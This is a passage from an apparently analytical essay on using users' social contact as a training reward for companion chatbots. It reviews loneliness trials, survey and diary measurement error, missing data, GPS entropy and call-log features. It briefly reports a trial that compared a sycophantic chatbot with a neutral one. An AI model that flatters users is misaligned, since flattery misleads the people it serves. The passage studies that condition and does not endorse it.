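Besides *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, however, Zhang and colleagues cite several other studies suggesting that AI companions ease loneliness or help people feel heard. These findings are compatible with the deactivation trial, because someone can feel better after talking with a chatbot and still be lonelier a month later than if they had spent the time with a friend.

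The apparent size of the benefit depends heavily on what researchers compare the chatbot with. Psychologists at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly divided 296 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted another person were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. The researchers had designed Sam using findings from relationship science, so it was not a deliberately poor chatbot.

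*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) calls its result initial evidence, which seems right. New students are surrounded by people who also want to make friends, and a stranger at the same university could become a real friend. A widower of seventy who texts a random stranger may get much less out of it. The experiment measured how two weeks of texting affected loneliness, so it doesn't show whether the students who texted the chatbot saw less of other people.

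Li told 404 Media that people feel less lonely or more connected immediately after talking to an AI. A developer who asked users at the end of each chat how lonely they felt would therefore probably reward whatever comforts people in the moment. The same users might report no benefit if asked two weeks later.

### The size of the effect

These trials give a rough idea of how large a change a reward signal would have to detect. The table converts some of their results into the chance that a randomly chosen person from the group with the higher average would score above a randomly chosen person from the other group, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the groups did not differ, the chance would be 50%.

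| Comparison | Outcome | Difference (standard deviations) | Chance of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks without AI and one day without | In-person interactions, from surveys | 0.18 | 55% |
| Two weeks without AI and one day without | Daily interactions, from diary prompts | 0.15 | 54% |
| Two weeks without AI and one day without | Time spent socialising | 0.13 (not significant) | 54% |
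| Neutral and sycophantic chatbot | Satisfaction with social interactions | 0.20 | 56% |
| Neutral and sycophantic chatbot | Time with other people | 0.03 (not significant) | 51% |

Even the largest of these differences is small for any one person. If users typically differ from the average by five interactions a day, an effect of 0.153 standard deviations is less than one extra interaction a day. The difference between the groups accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in how many interactions people have. Nearly all the rest comes from people's jobs, families, health and temperaments, and from errors in their answers.

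The first three rows also compare using AI with not using it, a much larger change than developers make between versions. If a new version recovered a tenth of the lost contact, the difference would be about 0.015 standard deviations, and detecting it would take roughly a hundred times as many users as detecting the full effect. Companies with hundreds of millions of users could still detect an average difference that small, but linking it to one reply in one user's conversation is far harder.

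The real effects could be larger. The gap in the deactivation trial was still growing when the trial ended. If only one participant in five gained contact, each of them would have gained about 0.75 standard deviations, enough to matter a great deal to that person. These trials also measured the effects of chatbots that were not trained to bring people together. A model that reminded users to reply to their friends, or helped them plan a dinner, might increase contact by more than giving up AI does, but no trial described here tested such a model.

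All the figures for contact in these studies come from participants' own answers. None of the researchers used a phone or a wearable to record whom people met or for how long, although the browser extension in the deactivation trial recorded part of participants' AI use. Two weeks after that trial's ban ended, the people who had given up AI for fourteen days reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the comparison group. Among the 326 participants who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in recorded time was only 0.11 standard deviations and could easily have been chance (p = 0.80). The two figures don't cover exactly the same people or AI services, but participants who had tried to cut down may have overstated how far they had succeeded. They may also have exaggerated when they reported seeing more people. If those answers were too high by 0.05 standard deviations,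 that would account for a third of the effect on daily interactions.

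## Asking users: questionnaires and diary prompts

People can misreport how much they see others without meaning to exaggerate. Psychologists who study surveys divide answering a question into four steps, each of which can introduce error: understanding the question, recalling what happened, estimating an answer from what comes to mind, and editing that answer before giving it.

### From a week to a number

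Suppose a companion app asks a man on Sunday evening, "How many hours did you spend with other people this week?" He spent three hours at lunch with his sister, five hours with a friend over two evenings, two hours on the phone with his father, and three hours at lunches with colleagues. The developer counts calls, so the right answer is 13.

| Step | What he does | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | Takes the question to mean friends and family in person, and leaves out the calls and the colleagues | 8 |
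| Recall | Forgets one of the evenings, which lasted two hours | 6 |
| Estimate | Doesn't add anything up, and settles on "about an hour a day" | 7 |
| Edit | Thinks seven sounds a bit sad, and says ten | 10 |

His answer is only three hours short because errors of −5, −2, +1 and +3 hours happened to partly offset each other, and they might not do so next week.

A developer who looks only at change from week to week avoids some of this. If the man always leaves out calls, the omission cancels out as long as he spends about the same time on them each week. But if his father falls ill and the two hours on the phone become six, the app will record no increase. Estimation is a worse problem for a reward, because someone who answers from a sense of his usual week will say "about ten" even in a week when he saw nobody, which is when the developer most needs an accurate answer.

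Social contact is also harder to recall than many other things. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, note that people struggle most to recall behaviour that is frequent and mixed in with the rest of their lives. Ten minutes with a neighbour on the stairs is easier to forget than a wedding.

### Reports against records

Few people keep a log of their face-to-face conversations, so most of the evidence about misreporting comes from phones and social media, where researchers can compare self-reports with device logs. Parry and colleagues combined 66 such comparisons from 44 studies, with a total sample of about 52,000. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, so logged use accounts for about 14% of the variation in what people report. If both measures follow bell curves, the heavier user in a randomly chosen pair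 will also report more use about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Parry and colleagues also compared group averages, and the average report was within 5% of the average log in only three of 49 comparisons. Twenty-three groups reported too much and 23 too little, so a developer couldn't correct the reports by scaling everybody's answers down.

Calls and texts are the closest match to social contact. According to Parry and colleagues, early studies that checked people's reports of calling and texting against phone companies' records also found only moderate correlations. It is probably easier to remember how often you called people than how often you talked to them in person, because a call has a clear beginning and end.

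Logs can also miss some use. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes a study of 49 students who reported 145 minutes of Facebook a day, while software on their computers recorded 26. The software didn't cover their phones, so phone use may explain some of the two-hour difference.

Broad questions work better, at least for groups. In *Wired to be connected?*, participants chose a range for their daily use of each app, and researchers compared the choice with logged use. People who chose 10 to 20 minutes of Facebook averaged 24 minutes, and those who chose more than an hour averaged 110 minutes. Individual answers were much less accurate. Among people who chose 10 to 20 minutes, logged use ranged from about 5 minutes to 66. Answers like these could help a developer compare two versions of a chatbot across thousands of users, but they are a poor measure of what happened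 to one user last week.

Asking about a recent period also seems to help. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared the logged social media use of 495 adolescents with their own reports. Logged use averaged 1.64 hours. The adolescents reported an average of 1.44 hours when describing the past year and 1.63 hours when asked after the tracking period. The second average is close to the logged one, but individual reports could still contain large errors that offset each other.

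The size of the error may also depend on the respondent. Parry and colleagues cite a study in which inaccuracy was related to well-being, and *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* reports that larger errors are associated with more depression and loneliness. If the same is true of social contact, the measure would be least accurate for lonely users, the people the reward is mainly meant to protect.

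All of these comparisons are between people, however. A reward would depend on changes in the same person, and someone who always reports double the true figure will still report rises and falls in the right direction. A correlation of 0.38 between people is compatible with good or bad tracking within a person. Developers should measure how well weekly answers track changes within a person before training on them.

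### Who is asking

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good, affects the last of the four steps, editing. *The Impact of Digital Devices on Children's Health*, a review of research on children's use of devices, lists it alongside recall error as a weakness of survey studies, especially those that rely on parents. People probably find it at least as uncomfortable to admit that they have seen nobody all week as to admit how long their child spends on a tablet.

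Users are unlikely to exaggerate their social activity by the same amount every week, so the error probably won't cancel in week-to-week comparisons. For example, a user who sees friends for ten hours one week might report ten. If that falls to four hours, he might be embarrassed and report seven. The developer would then see a drop of three hours when the real drop was six.

The obvious way to ask chatbot users a question is to have the chatbot ask it, but this could affect how candidly they answer. Survey researchers generally find that people admit more embarrassing things on a form they fill in alone than to a human interviewer. It isn't clear whether a companion chatbot is more like the form or the interviewer. People may be franker with it because it is a machine, but many users treat it as a friend, and people aren't always truthful with friends. There seems to be little direct evidence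 on how people answer a chatbot's questions about their social lives, so what follows is based on reasoning rather than findings.

Users' relationships with a chatbot can bias their reports of social activity in either direction. A user who has told it about his loneliness for months may want to give it good news, and overstate a dull evening at the pub. Another may say she has seen nobody because she enjoys the sympathy.

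A form uses the same words every week, but a chatbot that generates its own questions may change the wording. It might ask "Did you get to see anyone nice this week?" one Sunday and "Have you been on your own a lot?" the next, and people will answer those differently even if their weeks were identical. Users may also exaggerate their social contact if they learn that reporting little of it makes the app chat with them less.

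Finally, a chatbot can only ask people who open the app. A user who spends the weekend at a friend's house and doesn't open the app won't get the question, or will get it on Wednesday, when the weekend is harder to remember.

These problems arise even if training has not pushed the model to influence the answers. A developer could avoid most of them by sending a fixed form as a notification outside the chat and telling users that the chatbot will not see the result. However, the form would be less charming, and fewer people would answer it.

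### Asking during the day

Diary prompts reduce recall errors by asking about a shorter period. A suitable item would be "Were you talking with anyone just before this message arrived?", with the options "no", "yes, in person", "yes, on a call" and "yes, by text". Anyone who answers yes could then rate how much they enjoyed the conversation from 1 to 7. The developer also has to decide when to send the prompts.

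Random prompting sends the question at times that the user can't predict. In practice researchers usually restrict the randomness so that the prompts don't all arrive before lunch. For *The Role of Relationship Conflict for Momentary Loneliness and Affect*, a two-week study of older couples, researchers sent six short questionnaires a day between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., one in each two-hour window and at least an hour apart. On such a schedule, one user's day might look like this:

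| Time | Answer to "Were you talking with anyone?" |
|---|---|
| 9:40 | No |
| 11:15 | Yes, in person |
| 14:20 | No |
| 15:35 | Yes, on a call |
| 18:50 | No |
| 19:55 | No |

Two of the six answers are yes. If the whole week goes like this, the user says yes to 14 of 42 prompts. Because the prompts come at random times, the developer can estimate that he spent a third of the twelve-hour day in conversation, or about four hours, without asking him to add anything up. But 42 moments are a small sample of a week. If the prompts are roughly independent, the estimate has a standard error of about 50 minutes a day, even if every answer is accurate.

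Fixed-time prompting sends the question on a regular schedule. In *Valence and Motivation as Predictors of Student Time Use in Everyday Life*, an electronic diary signaled 154 students every hour on the hour while they were awake. Even spacing makes it easy to follow how one hour leads to the next. But people can anticipate the signal, and a question about the present moment will keep missing regular activities that fall between signals, such as a call to one's mother that always runs from 5:10 to 5:30.

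With event-triggered prompting, the user makes an entry each time a certain event happens, such as a conversation. *Routineness of Social Interactions Is Associated With Higher Affective Well-Being* (Luo, Yordanova and colleagues, 2024) uses 21 days of such entries from 103 Swiss people aged 65 to 84. Participants recorded every spoken interaction longer than five minutes and every exchange by text, email, letter or social media. For each one, they noted the time, whether it was in person or through a device, whether they knew the other person, and whether the place was private or public. The average participant entered about 95 interactions, or four to five a day. Half were face to face, 17% were text messages and 16% were phone calls.

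The app accepted entries for conversations up to three days old, but participants entered over 95% of them on the same day. The average delay was just under three hours. That is much better than asking people to remember a week, though Luo and colleagues could calculate the delay only for conversations that people entered, so it doesn't show how many they left out.

Studies of other event-triggered diaries suggest that people leave out a lot. *Occurrence of and Reasons for "Missing Events" in Mobile Dietary Assessments* covers three studies in which participants logged what they ate, and almost all of them said they had missed at least one entry. Daily reminders did not reduce that share. The most common reasons were technical problems and being busy, and in two of the studies people thought they had missed main meals more often than snacks. In *Implementation of Self-Initiated Event-Contingent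 Ecological Momentary Assessment for Environmental Exposures*, participants were asked to report unpleasant sounds and smells. Among those who used the app, 14 of 15 in one group and 14 of 22 in the other had experienced some that they never reported, most often because they forgot. People are more likely to remember a conversation than a bad smell, but a conversation also leaves them less free to make an entry.

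The student diary by Langener and colleagues used both approaches. For two of its four weeks, participants recorded each interaction as soon as it ended. For the other two, they answered five semi-random questionnaires a day and listed every interaction since the previous one. The researchers balanced which format came first. This is a good design for finding out which format misses more conversations, although the study's aim was to predict mood, using entries from both formats.

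Its data do show that a low count is hard to interpret. The eleven students whose data the researchers analysed logged between 8 and 162 interactions in four weeks. The one who logged 8 also completed 108 of the scheduled mood questionnaires, so that student was not ignoring the app. They may have had only two conversations a week that lasted over five minutes, or they may have found it tedious to enter each one. A reward based on the count would treat both cases as isolation. Some entries were impossible, such as one submitted at 21:24 that described an interaction lasting until midnight.

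### How many answers come back

Diary studies get high response rates compared with most surveys. The couples completed 89% of their questionnaires. In *Never miss a beep*, Reiter and Schoedel (2023) sent 26,750 prompts to 592 German adults over two 14-day periods, and participants answered 78.2%. They cite a meta-analysis by Wrzus and Neubauer in which people typically missed between 10% and 30% of prompts.

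These rates come from people who volunteered for research and were usually paid. Payment was the only feature of study design that made a difference in Wrzus and Neubauer's analysis. Reiter and Schoedel also excluded anyone who answered less than 20% of the prompts, on the grounds that they were not seriously taking part. A chatbot company would have many such users and could not leave them out, because the chatbot affects them too. Slingshot ruled out questionnaires for its mental-health chatbot partly because users stop answering them.

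It is less clear how fast response rates fall over time. Reiter and Schoedel cite one analysis in which people answered a smaller share of prompts in longer studies, but Wrzus and Neubauer found no such effect. *Capturing the Dynamics of the Social Environment Through Experience Sampling Methods* (Langener, Stulp and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 275 studies of people's social surroundings, most of them diary studies, and found that a typical diary ran for 15 days with about six questionnaires a day. A training signal would have to be collected for months or years. Research on questions that people can answer with one tap on a smartwatch is somewhat encouraging, because participants have kept answering them for as long as a year.

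The answers people do give may get worse as a diary goes on. They tend to come faster and vary less, which may mean that people have stopped thinking about the question. Le, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Collecting Self-reported Physical Activity and Posture Data Using Audio-based Ecological Momentary Assessment*, let some participants say "same" if nothing had changed since the previous prompt, but withdrew the option after one of them said "same" for 637 minutes in a row.

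Asking people about their behaviour can also change it, which researchers call reactivity. A person who has ticked "no" five times on a Saturday may ring somebody as a result. That would be good for the user, but the developer would be crediting the model with an effect of the questionnaire. Some studies of reactivity have found changes in behaviour or feelings, and others have found none.

Some diary studies have found that people report more negative feelings on the first day than on later days, even when researchers assign the starting dates at random. New users could therefore seem to become less lonely during their first week whatever the chatbot said to them. A reward based on each user's change from their own starting point would include this false improvement. A developer could discard the first few days, or prompt users of two model versions in the same way and compare them, since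 both groups would show the same drop.

### Missing answers when users are in company

Prompts are hardest to answer when the user is with other people, which is when the answer matters most for this proposal. Le and colleagues had participants say aloud what they were doing each time a headset beeped or a watch vibrated, which happened every two to five minutes. Asked when this was inconvenient, 13 of the 15 people who used the system in daily life and 16 of the 18 who tried it for an hour voiced concern about answering near others. The agreement is strong, although four people took part in both studies and asking about inconvenience encourages complaints.

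Participants said they had stayed silent during meetings, classes, a presentation and a wedding ceremony. One was not allowed to wear the headset with customers. Another repeatedly had to explain the beeps to friends, and was asked by co-workers whether they were narrating their day out of boredom. Recordings with conversation in the background were also more likely to contain no answer. Participants reported no such trouble with questions they could answer by tapping a watch. They answered a somewhat larger share of those (73.9%, compared with 67.7%), though the tapped questions came only four times an hour. A voice assistant that asked users aloud whether they were with other people would have the same problem as the headset.

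Even if answering takes only a tap, a person at dinner with friends may not look at the phone for two hours. In Reiter and Schoedel's study, the app showed a prompt only once the participant had started using the phone. If they didn't touch it during the allotted part of the day, the prompt lapsed and the researchers did not count it as missed. The 78.2% response rate therefore leaves out some of the most absorbing parts of people's days.

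Statisticians call data "not missing at random" when the chance that a value is missing depends on the value itself. That happens here because users are less likely to answer a prompt when they are with other people. Suppose a man receives 42 prompts a week. He would probably answer more of them in a quiet week, when he works at home and spends the odd evening with his flatmate, with his phone beside him, than in the following week, when he goes to a friend's wedding and stays for three days.

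| | Quiet week | Sociable week |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that arrived while he was with people | 14 | 24 |
| How many of those he answered | 12 | 6 |
| Prompts that arrived while he was alone | 28 | 18 |
| How many of those he answered | 25 | 16 |
| True share of prompts with people | 33% (14 of 42) | 57% (24 of 42) |
| Share among his answers | 32% (12 of 37) | 27% (6 of 22) |

His time with people rose from a third of the week to well over half, but the measure fell. If the developer trained on these numbers, the chatbot would become less likely to say what it said before the wedding.

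Let p be the true share of time a user spends in company, c the chance that they answer a prompt in company, and s the chance that they answer one alone. The share of time in company that the developer sees in the answers is then pc / (pc + (1 − p)s), which equals p only when c and s are the same. A developer who knew c and s could calculate p, but finding them requires knowing whether the user was in company during the missed prompts.

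Without that knowledge, the developer can only set lower and upper limits on how often the man had company. In the sociable week, he had company at 6 of 42 prompts (14%) if he was alone for every prompt he missed, and at 26 of 42 (62%) if he had company for all of them. For the quiet week, the limits are 29% and 40%. The ranges overlap, so the answers can't show which week was more sociable.

The size of this bias in practice is uncertain. Reiter and Schoedel found that people answered slightly more often at home and slightly less often on trains or in noisy places. Without data on how often each person had answered before, their best model could tell an answered prompt from a missed one only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *Eavesdropping on Missing Data*, Sun, Rhemtulla and Vazire (2021) had 228 students wear audio recorders, which let the researchers hear what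 students were doing when they missed a prompt. According to Reiter and Schoedel, adding this kind of context improved predictions by no more than two percentage points in that study and a similar one.

However, prediction accuracy is a poor test of bias. Suppose people answer 80% of prompts when alone and 60% in company. In both cases the best guess is that the person will answer, so knowing whether they have company doesn't improve the guesses. But someone who spends half their time with others would appear to spend only 43% of it with them.

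Several design changes would help with missed prompts. Participants in the couples study could postpone a questionnaire up to four times, by 5 to 15 minutes each time. That is long enough for a conversation in the kitchen but not for a wedding. The app could instead ask about everything since the last answer, as Langener and colleagues did for half of their student diary. This fills the gap but brings back some of the recall error. *In the moment, out of reach?* asked adolescents each morning which of the previous day's prompts they had missed, and why. The reasons were mostly sleep, school and work. If a chatbot company asked in the same way whether the user had been with people, it could fill in many of the missing answers with a single tap, though users who ignore prompts may ignore that question too.

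Some users miss prompts because they have lost interest in the app or feel too low to pick up the phone, so counting every missed prompt as time spent with other people would be simpler but wrong in those cases.

### What only the user can report

Self-report is worth the trouble despite its many faults because the user is usually the only source of information about what social contact was like. A phone can sometimes measure the amount of contact. In their review, Langener, Stulp and colleagues distinguish between what people do and what they feel or think about it, and note that sensors measure the second only indirectly.

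In the student diary, participants could record a conversation as catching up, joking around, making plans, complaining or arguing. Two hours with a critical father and two hours with an old friend may look the same in phone data, but users can tell the developer which was which in a few seconds. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, this kind of measure differed between the sycophantic chatbot and the neutral one, but hours spent with other people did not.

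Outside observers can judge some aspects of a person's social interactions from recordings. In *Is Well-Being Associated With the Quantity and Quality of Social Interactions?*, Sun, Harris and Vazire had 256 people wear audio recorders and answer diary prompts, which gave them both an observer's measure of each person's interactions and the person's own. They used both because most research on relationships and well-being relies on self-report for each, and a person's general outlook can affect both answers. A cheerful user may report more conversations and better ones, so a developer who combined reported hours with reported enjoyment would count that cheerfulness twice.

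Diary researchers have not made full use of this advantage. Of the 238 studies in the review that used only diaries, about 41% asked whether the participant was alone and 40% whether they were interacting with anyone, but only 24% asked about the content or quality of an interaction. More than 70% of the diary studies did not validate their measures of social life. A company that copied a question from a published diary study would therefore often be training on answers to an unvalidated question.

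## Location, calls and messages as traces of contact

The man who stopped answering diary prompts at his friend's wedding probably had his phone in his pocket for much of the weekend. It could have recorded a journey on Friday, three days at a hotel and hardly any calls. Passive sensing like this avoids several faults of self-report, because the user doesn't have to recall, estimate or answer anything. But locations and calls are only traces of contact, and the developer would still have to work out whether three days at a hotel meant a wedding or a business trip.

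Researchers call this kind of inference digital phenotyping, after "phenotype", the biological term for an organism's observable characteristics. Torous, Kiang and colleagues (2016), in *New Tools for New Research in Psychiatry*, introduced the term for measuring people moment by moment in their daily lives, using data from phones and other devices. They hoped to spot, for example, early signs of relapse in schizophrenia. *Innovative Digital Cognitive Behavioral Treatment for Insomnia Disorder in Adults (dCBT-i)* credits the idea to a 2015 paper by Jain and colleagues, and relates it to the biologist Richard Dawkins's argument that what an animal builds, such as a beaver's dam, is also an expression of its genes.

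Torous and colleagues described Beiwe, a research app that records a phone's location, its movement and when its screen is on. It also scans for nearby devices, which may indicate company, and on Android phones it copies the log of calls and text messages, but not their content. The app collects about a million observations per person per day. It shows participants almost none of these data so that they don't change their behaviour in response, a problem that is harder to avoid with diary prompts.

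### From points to places

A GPS reading consists of a latitude, a longitude and a time. A phone that takes one every five minutes produces 288 a day, which the developer has to turn into places. Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*, did so in three steps:

1. They estimated the speed at each reading and kept only those below 1 km/h, so that a bus journey would not count as a series of places.
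2. They grouped the remaining readings into clusters. They began with a single cluster and added more until every reading was within 500 metres of the centre of its cluster.
3. They labelled one cluster as home. It had to be among the three the person visited most, and the one where they spent the most time between midnight and 6 a.m.

These rules were reasonable for a study of movement, but they produce errors when used to measure contact. A friend's flat three streets away may fall into the same cluster as the user's home, so an evening there would count as an evening at home. The rule for finding home worked because nobody in the study worked nights. It would identify the hospital as the home of a nurse on permanent night shifts.

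Once the developer has clusters, it can calculate features, which are numbers that summarise a day or a week of movement.

| Feature | How to calculate it | A mistake it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Time at home | Share of readings in the home cluster | A host giving a dinner party looks isolated |
| Distance travelled | Sum of the distances between successive readings | A long drive alone looks better than lunch next door |
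| Number of places | Number of clusters | A petrol station counts as much as a friend's house |
| Location entropy | How evenly the person divides their time among the clusters | See the example below |

Suppose a user visits N places and spends a share pᵢ of their time at place i. Then:

- entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ
- normalised entropy = (−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) / ln N

Location entropy is 0 for someone who never leaves one place. Its maximum for someone who visits N places is ln N, reached when they divide their time equally among them. Dividing by ln N puts everyone on a scale from 0 to 1, however many places they visit.

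A reward based on normalised location entropy can score a man who hardly speaks to anyone more than three times as high as a woman who is with her family nearly all day. Suppose the man spends 50% of his time at home, where he lives alone, 30% in a rented workshop, where he works by himself, and 20% in a public library. His entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.030, and dividing by ln 3 (1.099) gives 0.94. The woman spends 95% of her time at home with her partner and three children and 5% at the supermarket. Her entropy is 0.049 + 0.150 = 0.199, and dividing by ln 2 (0.693) gives 0.29.

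Looking only at changes within one person doesn't solve this. Suppose the mother starts visiting a new friend for an hour a week. Her entropy rises from 0.20 to 0.23, but her normalised entropy falls from 0.29 to 0.21, because the developer divides by a larger number now that she has three places instead of two. The developer would then penalise a model that had encouraged the friendship.

### Why researchers use location at all

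Several location features are related to depression. In the 2015 study, 18 people had enough GPS data to analyse, and those who divided their time more evenly among places tended to report fewer symptoms on a standard depression questionnaire (normalised entropy and depression scores had a correlation of −0.58). Saeb, Lattie and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between mobile phone location sensor data and depressive symptom severity*, repeated the analysis on data from 48 students followed for ten weeks. Among the 38 who completed the final questionnaire, the correlation with depression was −0.44 for normalised entropy, 0.43 for time at home and −0.18 for distance travelled, the last of which was not statistically significant.

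Two very different groups gave similar results, which is encouraging, but neither analysis measured whom participants saw. Depressed people may go out less and also see fewer people, and these correlations can't show whether location reflects how many people they see or only how much they go out.

Time at home correlated more strongly with depression at weekends (0.50) than on weekdays (0.37), perhaps because classes determine where students go from Monday to Friday. The sample was too small to test whether that difference was real. If it is, a developer might do better to ignore working days, though it would then need to know which days each user has off, since these may not be at the weekend.

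A reward would depend on changes within one person, for which there is less evidence. *Dynamic Bidirectional Associations Between Global Positioning System Mobility and Ecological Momentary Assessment*, which used six months of data, found that people with mood disorders reported a more depressed mood when they spent more time at home than on the previous day. Changes in their normalised entropy did not predict their mood. Time at home therefore looks like the better measure for tracking one person, and it is easier to explain to users.

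Entropy is also easy to get backwards. *Digital health tools for the passive monitoring of depression*, a systematic review, describes high entropy as spending more time in fewer places, the opposite of Saeb and colleagues' definition. A developer who relied on that description could mistakenly reward the model when users began to spend their time in fewer places.

### Calls and messages

Call logs are more direct evidence of social contact than location data, because a call involves another person. For each call, Beiwe records the date and time, a code for the other person's number, the duration, and whether the call was incoming, outgoing or missed. For each text message, it records the time, direction, code and number of characters. The usual features are the number of calls, their total duration, the number of distinct contacts, and the share of calls that the user made, which is meant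 to capture whether the user takes the initiative.

Suppose a man's call log for one week contains three 40-minute calls to his father, a three-minute call from his dentist's receptionist and four one-minute calls from delivery drivers. A friend also rang him twice. He missed both calls, replied on WhatsApp and met her for dinner.

| Feature | Value | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed calls | 8 | Five of them were errands |
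| Total duration | 127 minutes | 120 of these were with his father |
| Distinct contacts | 6 | Only his father is part of his social life |
| Share of calls he made | 38% (3 of 8) | The delivery drivers lower it |

Call duration is the best indicator of social contact in a call log, because people usually talk to their fathers for longer than to delivery drivers, but an hour on hold to an insurance company would count as well. Call logs also miss time spent in person, so a friend a user had dinner with might appear only as two missed calls.

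For many users, calls and texts are now a small part of how they keep in touch. Haucke, Heinzel and Liu (2025), in *Objective risk and protective factors for momentary and daily loneliness*, recorded phone use by adults in Germany in 2020 and 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants averaged about 29 minutes a day on messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram and 14 minutes on phone calls. Their text messages came to 89 characters a day, roughly one sentence. A developer who read only the call and text logs would miss most of this communication, and the logs could be empty for a migrant who video-calls her parents every evening through a messaging app.

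The developer could count minutes in messaging apps instead, but then it would no longer know whom the user was in touch with, if anyone. Twenty minutes on WhatsApp might be spent talking with a sister or reading a backlog of messages about a school bake sale. App categories also overlap. Haucke and colleagues counted Instagram as social media, although many people use it to message friends.

### What apps may read

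Even these limited logs are mostly out of reach for a chatbot company. On Android, Google requires any app in its Play store that reads the call log or text messages to be the phone's default app for calls or texts, or its default assistant. The app may use the data only for a function essential to its main purpose, and never for advertising. It must stop reading the logs as soon as it loses its default role. Google allows exceptions, which in 2018 included caller identification, spam blocking and copying messages between devices, according to XDA Developers, a website about Android. Google has since narrowed the permitted uses. Apps can no longer read the call log to verify an account by phone call, according to a 2026 Google notice.

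A companion chatbot would not normally qualify under these rules, but a general-purpose assistant might, because users can make it their phone's default assistant. The company would then have to persuade Google that measuring users' social lives to train a model is essential to what an assistant does, which seems hard to argue.

Researchers are less restricted, since people can install Android apps from outside the Play store. *Understanding the game experiences and mental health of youth*, the protocol for a study in Quebec, has Android users download Beiwe from a website. That study collects only location, movement and screen time, but some researchers still record calls and texts. *A Dual In-Person and Remote Assessment Approach to Developing Digital End Points* (Yorke, Boatman and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that logs both for 28 days on the phones of autistic and non-autistic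 participants. A company with millions of users could not realistically ask all of them to install its product this way.

iPhone apps could not read call or text logs when Torous and colleagues wrote in 2016. Apple now lets approved research apps read totals for a period, including the number of calls received, the number made, their combined length and the number of contacts involved. Apple provides similar counts for messages, but only for its own Messages app. A developer could calculate all four call features from these totals, but could not separate calls with the user's father from calls with delivery drivers, or leave out calls with an abusive former partner, because the totals don't include individual calls.

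Researchers must also submit a proposal to Apple to get access to these totals, according to Research and Care's *Getting Started, Development*. Avicenna Research, which helps researchers run such studies, lists a letter of ethics approval and a consent form among the requirements for collecting data from real participants. According to Apple's *Sensor & Usage Data & Privacy*, users agree to share each category of data separately, and the phone holds the data for about a day, or up to seven days for some types, so that users can delete anything they don't want to share. A one-day delay would not matter for a weekly reward, but it is hard to present a permanent feature of a commercial chatbot as a research study.

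Location is the trace a chatbot company could most easily collect on both kinds of phone, if the user agreed, but it is less directly related to contact than calls are.

### What the traces predict

Haucke and colleagues tested whether calls, texts and app use predict loneliness. For seven days, 280 people answered eight prompts a day about how lonely they had felt in the past hour, from 0 to 100, and how long their last social contact had lasted. They also rated their loneliness every evening. The table shows how much lonelier people were, in points, when a measure was one standard deviation above their own average.

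| Measure | Loneliness over the day | Loneliness in the past hour |
|---|---|---|
| Contact that the person reported | −2.9 | −2.6 |
| Time on messaging apps | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Time on social media | +0.1 (not significant) | +0.5 |
| Duration of phone calls | +0.4 (not significant) | 0.0 (not significant) |
| Length of text messages | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.1 (not significant) |

People were less lonely when they reported more contact, but their calls and texts did not predict loneliness. Time on messaging apps predicted more loneliness, although the researchers had expected it to predict less. The effects are small, since daily loneliness scores had a standard deviation of about 23 points. The pattern was the same when comparing different people. For each standard deviation, those who reported more contact on average were 5.5 points less lonely over the day, and those who spent more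 time on messaging apps were 2.8 points lonelier.

Self-report has an advantage in this comparison, because a person's mood can affect both how much contact and how much loneliness they report. Call and text data were missing in 31% of cases because participants had to give extra consent, and the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates. When they used only complete records, the link between messaging and loneliness was about as strong but no longer statistically significant. They had also recruited only people who felt lonely at least occasionally, and such a narrow range can make correlations look weaker than they are.

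Haucke and colleagues found that people who felt lonelier at one prompt used messaging apps slightly more before the next, by 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of loneliness. They report no significant link between messaging app use and later loneliness. People may be writing to friends because they are lonely. If so, rewarding time on messaging apps would give the model high scores when its users were lonely, and penalising it would discourage them from reaching out.

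The study's findings on social media are harder to use. In the results, more social media use was followed by slightly less contact (−0.024, p = 0.044), but one passage in the discussion says it was followed by more. The result is more reliable than that passage, but an effect this small and this close to the significance threshold may not hold up in another sample.

Qirtas and colleagues used richer data, from ten weeks of phone and Fitbit records, to compare students who had only social loneliness with those who had only emotional loneliness. The socially lonely students moved between places less often (5.5 times a day compared with 7.4), walked about 500 fewer steps, and kept their phones unlocked for less time (about 400 minutes a day compared with 496). These differences make sense if people without a social network have fewer reasons to go out. The researchers also calculated many features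 of the students' calls, but none is among the differences they describe.

The socially lonely students had higher normalised entropy, 0.45 compared with 0.32 (a difference of 0.64 standard deviations). Qirtas and colleagues suggest that these students may have preferred familiar places. The difference could also be partly arithmetic, as with the mother and her new friend, because normalising divides entropy by a smaller number for people who visit fewer places. Either way, a reward based on normalised entropy would favour the students who lacked a social network.

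All of these differences are uncertain. The researchers started with 403 features per student, selected the most informative ones using the same students they compared, and describe no correction for the number of tests, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. They give a range of 0.55 to 0.73 for the size of the entropy difference, but with only 43 students in the two groups, roughly 0 to 1.3 would be more realistic. The narrower range may come from treating each student's many days as if they were separate people. At least one figure is also wrong, because the socially lonely students' average number of places is given as 1.5, which is outside its stated range of 1.67 to 2.53.

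Neither study tested whether phone data match the time people spend with others, which a developer would need to know before using the data as a proxy for contact.

### Gaps in the record

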